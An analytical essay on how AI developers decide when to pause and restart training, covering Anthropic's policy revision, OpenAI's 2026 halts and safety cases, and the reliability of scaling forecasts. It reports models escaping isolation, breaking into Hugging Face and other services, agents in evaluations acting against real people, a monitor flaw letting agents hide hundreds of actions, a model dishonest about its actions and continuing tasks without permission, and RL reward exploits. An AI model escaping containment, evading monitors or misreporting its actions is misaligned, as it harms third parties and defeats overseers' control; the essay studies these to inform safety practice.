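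Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must publish one within 30 days if it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. Version 3.4 gives no figure for "significantly", so Anthropic has to judge whether a change qualifies.

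Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. More thorough studies, including a large laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had been slow to act, and the protections for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to expensive protections or a pause.

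None of these is a reason for dropping the compute interval in particular, and Anthropic does not give one. The slow studies come closest, because if a test takes longer than the next step, its result arrives too late to inform the decision about that step. A chemist would normally hold the next batch until the result came back, and a developer could do the same. Anthropic moved away from implied commitments to wait, mainly because its competitors might not.

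How much the change matters depends partly on how fast models improve. Anthropic defines a threshold for faster AI progress using the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At a steady pace, effective compute would grow 1.7-fold in three months, threefold in six, and fourfold in about seven and a half. Reports every three to six months would therefore come more often than tests under the old fourfold compute interval.

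The comparison reverses if progress speeds up. In the same example, doubling the rate of progress would increase effective compute 81-fold in a year. It would grow ninefold in six months, and a test required at every fourfold increase would be due in just under four months. Faster progress therefore means more growth between tests under a fixed period, while a fixed factor keeps that growth constant. The requirement to analyse a significantly more capable model separately partly compensates for this, provided the company recognises such a model promptly.

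The greater loss is in required testing during a training run. The 2023 rule would have required three tests during the 100-day run in the first table. Under version 3.4, that run could begin and end between two Risk Reports. These reports must cover publicly released models and certain models used inside the company, but not a checkpoint that nobody is using yet. Anthropic may well continue to test checkpoints, but its policy no longer requires it to do so at any set point in training.

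A report also differs from a stop point in its timing. At the Molecular Foundry, the researcher and supervisor discuss a larger batch before anyone makes it. The company can use a Risk Report to review a decision it has already made to use a model internally, and version 3.4 specifically calls for such reviews. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what it means for further development, so named people can halt the work. However, the policy doesn't set an amount of training at which work must pause until they decide.

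Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive on closer reading. They regard the reports as a real gain in openness, especially about models the public can't use yet, and would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Their argument is a good defence of the reports but is less relevant to the interval, because Anthropic could publish reports and also test at every fourfold increase.

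Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify a compute interval, but another document might, such as the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal obligations.

### OpenAI and other developers

Other companies have chosen different intervals. OpenAI's 2023 framework reportedly called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, while Google DeepMind's 2024 framework reportedly aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. At those intervals, a hundredfold increase would lead to six tests at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind.

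By 2025, OpenAI was emphasising tests that could keep up with more frequent changes to its models. It described a growing set of automated tests, along with slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things. This division of labour is sensible, and chemists do something similar when they scan a few milligrams before committing a larger sample to a reaction calorimeter. Dividing the work this way makes frequent testing easier, but a developer still has to decide when to test.

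OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under various AI laws. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, and the models the framework covers go through a set of tests before release, but the chapter on risk assessment sets no interval between evaluations in compute or months. The document is also the public summary of a fuller framework under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the fuller version may be more specific.

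A test before release is a useful stop point for dangers that begin when customers get access, but it comes too late for dangers that begin during training or while staff use the model internally. OpenAI makes this distinction by requiring adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level of capability, and safeguards during development as well for one that reaches "Critical", the level at which a model could open up entirely new ways of causing severe harm. To meet the second requirement, OpenAI has to find out during development that a model is approaching the Critical level, either by testing it partway through the training run or by making a reliable forecast from a smaller model.

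## Pausing and restarting AI training in 2026

OpenAI first applied its rule for Critical models in August 2026, to a model called Astra. It had already halted other work after a security incident in July, and another incident in September led to a wider pause. The table lists the halts in order and gives an assessment of whether OpenAI had written down the condition for each beforehand.

| When | What OpenAI halted | How the halt ended | Condition written beforehand? |
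|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research tasks in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Task by task, under new controls | No |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of a stricter security standard | Task by task, after a move to safer systems | Yes |
| August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | No |
| August | The largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | No |
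| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | RL training resumed on 1 October | Only for the affected run |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the release | Partly |

### July: a stop after an incident

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and reduced some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

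OpenAI responded by pausing *inference* (running a model to produce output) for frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately about each remaining task. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

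OpenAI improvised this stop and spent the following weeks working out the security requirements for resuming. The improvisation was sensible because OpenAI paused every research task that shared the dangerous feature, including tasks that had caused no trouble. After the first ignition at the University of Hawaii, by contrast, the supervisor warned a researcher not to use one vessel but left a larger tank with the same gas mixture in use.

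### Astra and the written rule

The Astra stop followed a rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 that requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI also paused internal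 work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI acted before it was sure of the level, which it confirmed only on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, 25 days after the first announcement. Waiting for confirmation would have meant nearly a month of development under the old security. A chemist follows the same principle when giving an untested compound the highest hazard rating until someone has measured its hazard.

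The framework was much vaguer about restarting. It calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and OpenAI had to turn that phrase into a security standard while work was already on hold. Once the standard existed, each task either met it or did not. On 18 August some Astra training and evaluation did, but a significant number of tasks were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment research first. (*Alignment* is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

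### The August pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run. The company cited the July incident and the evidence about Astra, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework.

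The rule for Critical models explains why Astra's development slowed, but it does not require a pause for models below that level, so the two-week pause is best counted as improvised. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them itself to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) and extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. These repairs are useful, but OpenAI did not specify a test result required before training could resume. Similarly, a chemist who fits a better stirrer after a batch overheats still needs a run that stays within its temperature limit.

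OpenAI came closer to a scale series with its largest run. While that run was on hold, the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. A chemist would also test at a smaller size before committing to a larger one, but the August announcement gave no threshold the results had to meet. Without one, people who want the large run to go ahead can treat almost any reassuring result as enough.

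Pauses of this length set a developer back only a little. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of fast progress, a developer misses about 9% growth in a two-week pause and about 7% in an eleven-day pause. Competitors keep working during a pause, so it may still hurt a company. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research.

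### September: a second escape

The August repairs included stronger isolation of risky work from the internet. But in September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Either the repairs had missed the error or somebody introduced it later. OpenAI contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

News reports disagree about the date of the incident. A syndicated story carried by NDTV gives 2 September. The Tribune quotes an OpenAI account from the time of the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. In that account, training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, so the pause began on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post, also dates the incident to 20 September. The 2 September date looks like a typo for 20 September.

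An existing OpenAI rule covered part of this stop. Since August, staff had been expected to pause any activity that seemed to have crossed a critical security boundary, unless they could show within half an hour that the alarm was false. A model that reached the internet from an isolated training run would fit that description. But the rule applied only to the activity that raised the alarm, and OpenAI also halted its other top models. That wider pause was improvised, and it was again the right response to a fault that other runs might share.

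To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched or tightened the weaknesses they had exploited, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

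Those results are better evidence than the list of repairs in August, because the company tried to make its own protections fail, but they are still hard to interpret. Each flaw the agents found is one fewer to worry about, but finding many also suggests that others remain. A second search that found nothing after the repairs would be more informative. In the summary that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reported no easy way onto the internet that would also have kept the agents hidden from its monitors. That statement could be true even if there were a route that took some effort or one that the monitors would notice.

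OpenAI also moved frontier model training offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, which models can browse without reaching a live site. Models still get the browsers and coding tools their tasks require, and OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. This is the strongest argument for restarting, because a model without an internet connection has less chance to cause harm outside its training environment. But the argument depends on the isolation working, and isolation had failed in both July and September. OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained how good those safeguards must be.

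### What METR and Redwood Research checked

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified the repairs before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the findings came from a pilot review earlier in the year. The review found several new weaknesses in an internal OpenAI system, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

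OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified those fixes, so their review is evidence that the weaknesses existed but not that OpenAI fixed them. The review is also of limited use as a check on the October restart. The monitoring weakness matters most here, because OpenAI's assurance about internet routes depends on its monitors detecting what an agent does.

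A stop triggered by an incident also can't happen until someone notices the incident. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. OpenAI presumably discovered at least some of these actions only during the review, too late to halt the work that caused them.

### Pauses at Anthropic and AISI

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had also paused training, for several weeks, in its higher-risk RL environments. An *RL environment* is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, such as a computer system it has to search for flaws. Anthropic chose what to pause by the danger of the task, whereas OpenAI chose mainly by model in its August pause in RL. Pausing only some environments lets the rest of training continue, much as a chemist might drop one reagent from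 every experiment and keep working. This works only if the company knows which tasks are risky. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify an amount of training at which work must pause, so this pause was probably improvised too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was clearer about its restart than either company. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made these changes and could resume most of its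 evaluation work.

AISI's stop was as improvised as OpenAI's, but AISI published its conditions for restarting while the work was still halted, so outsiders could later compare them with what it did. But AISI judged its own progress, and it listed "live monitoring" as a task to complete without stating how well the monitoring had to work. Testing models is also less commercially urgent than training them, so it is easier to delay.

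### Thirty minutes to resolve an alert

OpenAI used the August pause to set a rule for future alarms. In its monitoring system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any reasoning it wrote down and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

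Doubt leads to a pause, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. But the activity continues while the teams investigate, and if both periods run their full length, an hour passes between the first sign of a problem and the stop. Chemists at the Molecular Foundry follow a stricter rule that whoever sees a problem must stop immediately.

False alarms probably explain the difference. If a monitor raised ten false alarms of the gravest kind every day and each took half an hour to resolve, stopping immediately would halt the run for five hours a day. That might be acceptable for work with dangerous tools, since a paused training run loses only time, but it would put pressure on staff to make the monitor less sensitive. Whether half an hour is short enough depends on how much harm a model can do in that time, and a model skilled at cyberattacks may be able to do a great deal.

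OpenAI estimates that the monitoring already adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring applies to all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, and to every use of Astra with tools.

Later rules rely less on someone deciding in time. In September OpenAI proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set period, for example because the person on call is asleep. By November its rules included an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The same event had led to an improvised pause on 20 September, but it was now a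 predefined stop point that did not require a meeting.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, with its top models still on hold, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for what a developer should write down before it continues training. It argues that every frontier RL run should require structured safety documentation, ideally good enough to count as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and describes them as arguments about deploying a system.

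A safety case for training is hard to make because the model changes during the run. A case that holds on the first day may not hold on the fiftieth. It needs limits like those the Foundry writes into its forms, so that any change beyond them requires a new safety case. OpenAI accepts that new abilities make it hard to reach the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and it calls safety cases an aspiration. It seems unlikely that a complete safety case supported the restart three days later.

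The guidelines are more definite about evidence and people. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the technical measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for finding loopholes in its tasks.
- They should track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for this that block further work.
- They should store records of its actions where nobody can alter them.
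- They should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the training environment, after a safety analysis of doing so.

A threshold that blocks further work fully counts as a stop point if the developer sets the number before seeing the result. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

According to 杨's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Giving each reviewer a veto makes stopping easier than continuing, which suits a decision where wrongly approving a run could do more harm than delaying it. If each of three reviewers had an even chance of spotting a bad case, and they judged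 independently, at least one would spot it 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower because they would read the same document and work for the same company.

OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives people who want the run to succeed a personal reason to take its safety seriously. It could also give them a reason to hide an incident, which would make the unalterable records important.

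In November OpenAI linked these documents to a technical control called Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that research jobs must register with Control Room before they can use a model, and that jobs involving AI agents also need an approved safety case. If someone withdraws a job's permission, the servers running the model reject its requests within 35 seconds, even if the rest of the job keeps running. OpenAI wants to reduce that delay to zero, but the half-hour allowed for human judgement is already about 50 times longer than the delay. The company has not published an independent test of the system or said how often staff have used it.

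### Reviews between stages, and a shelved release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages: research, use inside the company and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, it has no live internet access. During internal use, according to IT之家, employees may let it use the wider internet and the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure.

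These steps give a model access to more without making it larger. The nearest laboratory equivalent is taking a compound out of the fume hood, which can be dangerous even if the amount stays the same. A policy that tests only before release misses the risks of internal use, where an employee's account can give a model broad access. The review before internal use addresses this gap, but it does not by itself limit how far a model can grow during the research stage.

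In late September, before it published the three-stage scheme, OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from the last of these moves. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to train the same base model further with RL.

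OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models paused in September, so this stop was separate. It was also the most ordinary of the six. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business. Tests before a release are routine, so the decision point was planned, and the previous model gave the testers a definite standard for comparison. It is less clear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand how much worse a model could be and still be released. Returning to the base model is like a chemist returning to the last good intermediate after a final step fails, except that a saved model does not run out.

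### Outside assessors and shared thresholds

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company's internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run. An assessor in that position could check the kind of evidence OpenAI gathered by itself in August.

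Critics doubt that the assessors have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The limits on talking to employees could matter a lot, because employees are often the first to know that a colleague has explained away a warning. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI's own managers hold the vetoes over a run.

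By 1 December OpenAI was proposing that all leading developers stop at the same points. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan for developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

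A shared rule would address OpenAI's concern about its own pauses, which is that a company holding back alone may fall behind its rivals. It would also mean that decisions to stop were planned in advance. But OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

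## Do smaller training runs warn of what larger ones will do?

A scale series works only if each run helps predict the next. In chemistry, Semenov's condition relates the warmth of one batch to the risk of a runaway reaction in a larger one. AI developers have no comparable theory and rely on patterns in earlier training runs. These patterns are very good at predicting perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests for its shared thresholds, but less good at predicting what a model will be able to do.

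### Predicting the loss

Perplexity is one way of expressing a model's *loss*, the average penalty for predicting text badly. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0 for a token the model gave a 100% chance and about 2.3 for one it gave a 10% chance.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted the loss with *power laws*, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor always shrinks part of the loss by a fixed factor. Researchers call such formulas *scaling laws*. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses this one:

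L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to a hypothetical series of training runs that starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

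| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 4× | 2 billion | 40 billion | 2.41 | 9.0% |
| 100× | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 10,000× | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |

To forecast a large run, a developer trains a range of small models, fits the formula's five constants to the results, and then enters the large run's model size (N) and amount of data (D). *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this formula but fits it only to the best-tuned run at each combination of size and data, so a badly tuned large run will do worse than the forecast. The start of a run is also a poor guide, because the 2020 power law did not hold very early in training. Chemists have a similar problem when a reaction has an induction period, because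 its slow start doesn't show how fast it will go later.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results from GPT-4 itself. It used smaller runs with up to 10,000 times less compute, the same ratio as between a 1 mg and a 10 g batch in chemistry.

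OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval collection, using runs with up to 1,000 times less compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

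This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of recording no success. Yet developers most need forecasts of the dangerous abilities that their small models don't seem to have.

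Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did better. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which models performed no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. GPT-3, for example, could add three-digit numbers once training reached about 2.3 × 10²² operations, but could add four- or five-digit numbers only once it reached 3.1 × 10²³.

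The most instructive case is a test of word meaning called Word in Context. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design but used about eight times as much compute, then beat chance. An eightfold increase is only one and a half of Anthropic's old fourfold testing intervals, so a model that showed no sign of an ability at one test could have had it two tests later.

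Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model independently gets each of n parts right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. Even if p rises steadily, pⁿ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

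Suppose a task has ten steps. Each model in a series is larger than the last by a fixed factor, and each increase in size halves the loss per step.

| Model | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Wrong steps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
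| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 50 such tasks, the first model would probably complete none, the second about one, the third seven and the fourth 18. Someone who saw only those scores might say that the ability appeared at the third model, but counting wrong steps would have shown progress from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

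The four GPT-3 models available for these experiments had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was 26-fold. A change between the last two models could have been gradual without anyone seeing it. This is a good argument for scaling up AI in small steps, whichever side is right about emergence.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and they found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still close to random. But this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also pointed to sudden gains on classification tasks, where scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that, for the LaMDA family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests vanished when they scored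 the probability the model gave to the right option.

That remedy does not always work. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three improved only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

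*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability a model gives to wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 30% probability answers correctly if the wrong ones get 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly if they get 50%, 10% and 10%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

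Both sides of the dispute have a point about safety. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do little damage, so completed tasks are the better measure of present danger. But single steps give better warning, and a developer that tests only for completed attacks could be surprised by a jump it could have predicted from its own data. The table is too simple for real forecasts because steps are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that notices and corrects its mistakes will complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

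### One small run may not be typical

Most of these studies train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random *seed*, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one from models that had learned to add longer numbers and one from models that had not.

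The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size could have seen one fail and the next size up succeed, and reported a sudden jump. With a different seed, the same researcher could have reported a smooth rise.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to 0% because they could not answer in the right format, while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Every copy of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. The two groups still appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

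If a dangerous ability appears in 20% of runs at some size, a developer who does a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run cost 1% as much as the large run, all 14 would add 14% to the cost. For the same reason, Mattox and colleagues want a reaction to work several times on a small scale before anyone enlarges it. Resetting a few layers takes less compute than training a model again from scratch but is only a substitute for it, and frontier models may vary much less than these small ones.

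### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Since much of a model's improvement now comes from RL, a developer also needs to predict what more RL will do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this problem. They trained models mainly on maths problems with answers a computer can check, and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training. A power law fitted the results poorly because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

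R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C hours of processor time, R₀ the rate at the start and A the ceiling. M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and predicted the rest up to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the curve up to 45,000. These extrapolations are much shorter than OpenAI's for GPT-4. Each also predicts the later part of a run from its earlier part, so they resemble testing checkpoints more than running a series of separate batches.

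Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their own method. At that value, a model has made 20% of its eventual gain from RL when compute reaches half of M, and 80% when it reaches twice M. A single fourfold increase in RL compute can therefore produce 60% of the eventual gain. A developer testing at fourfold intervals could find little improvement at one test and most of it at the next, even though performance rose smoothly in between.

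Small runs can also make the wrong method look better. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led at first fell behind with more compute, and that some design choices made training unstable beyond roughly 4,000 hours. A developer who stopped at 3,000 hours would have seen a stable run. Among these studies, this is the closest parallel to a chemical reaction that stays under control until the next increase in scale. In both cases, the cause was already present in the smaller run.

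Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether such forecasts also work for skills outside the training data. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on maths for 200 steps, fitted two curves to its scores, one that levelled off and one that kept rising, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps and separated only in the later steps, which a developer would be relying on them to predict.

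| What researchers predicted | How far beyond the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | Up to 10,000-fold | Very accurate |
| GPT-4's success on programming problems | Up to 1,000-fold | Accurate, except on the easiest problems |
| Maths pass rate during RL (Khatri and colleagues) | Two- to threefold | Close |
| Maths scores during RL (Cheng and colleagues) | Nearly twofold | Reliable |
| Coding and planning scores during RL (Cheng and colleagues) | Nearly twofold | Less reliable |

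The last row is the most relevant to safety. Developers don't usually set out to train a model to help with weapons, so a dangerous ability is more likely to be a side effect of training for something else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same maths training changed two base models' performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. Good results in maths therefore did not predict performance on those other tasks.

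A forecast can also predict the score correctly without showing how the model earned it. Suppose the pass rate in an RL environment rises from 40% to 60%, but by the end a quarter of the successes come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The genuine pass rate is then 45%, yet the recorded curve could still be smooth and match its forecast. An earlier checkpoint can warn of the problem only if someone reads a sample of its successful attempts and tracks the share of exploits separately. Even then, the sample can miss rare exploits. If one success in 1,000 is an exploit, someone who reads 100 successes has about a 90% chance of finding none.

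A model's behavior can get worse as its ability improves. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was less honest about its actions than the model before it, and rising scores would not have predicted that.

### When the recipe changes too

Forecasts worked best when researchers followed the chemist's rule of changing only the quantity. OpenAI based its predictions for GPT-4 on small models trained with the same methods. Khatri and colleagues state that their curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Few new frontier models meet that condition, since developers also change the data, algorithms, tools and post-training.

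Small changes in the training recipe can greatly affect the results. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling on its pass rate from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of their final method varied by only about two points. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 maths problems, scores levelled off later in training, whereas they had kept rising in the run on maths alone, so a forecast based on either run would have been wrong for the other. Wei and colleagues note that better data may also lower the compute at which an ability first appears, so a developer can reach a dangerous level of ability sooner than its older models suggest.

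Effective compute is an attempt to count these changes. In Anthropic's example, it grows ninefold in a year, but a chemist would recognise only the threefold growth in computation as a change in quantity. The rest comes from improved algorithms. Counting them is more accurate than ignoring them, but it doesn't restore the conditions under which the forecasts worked.

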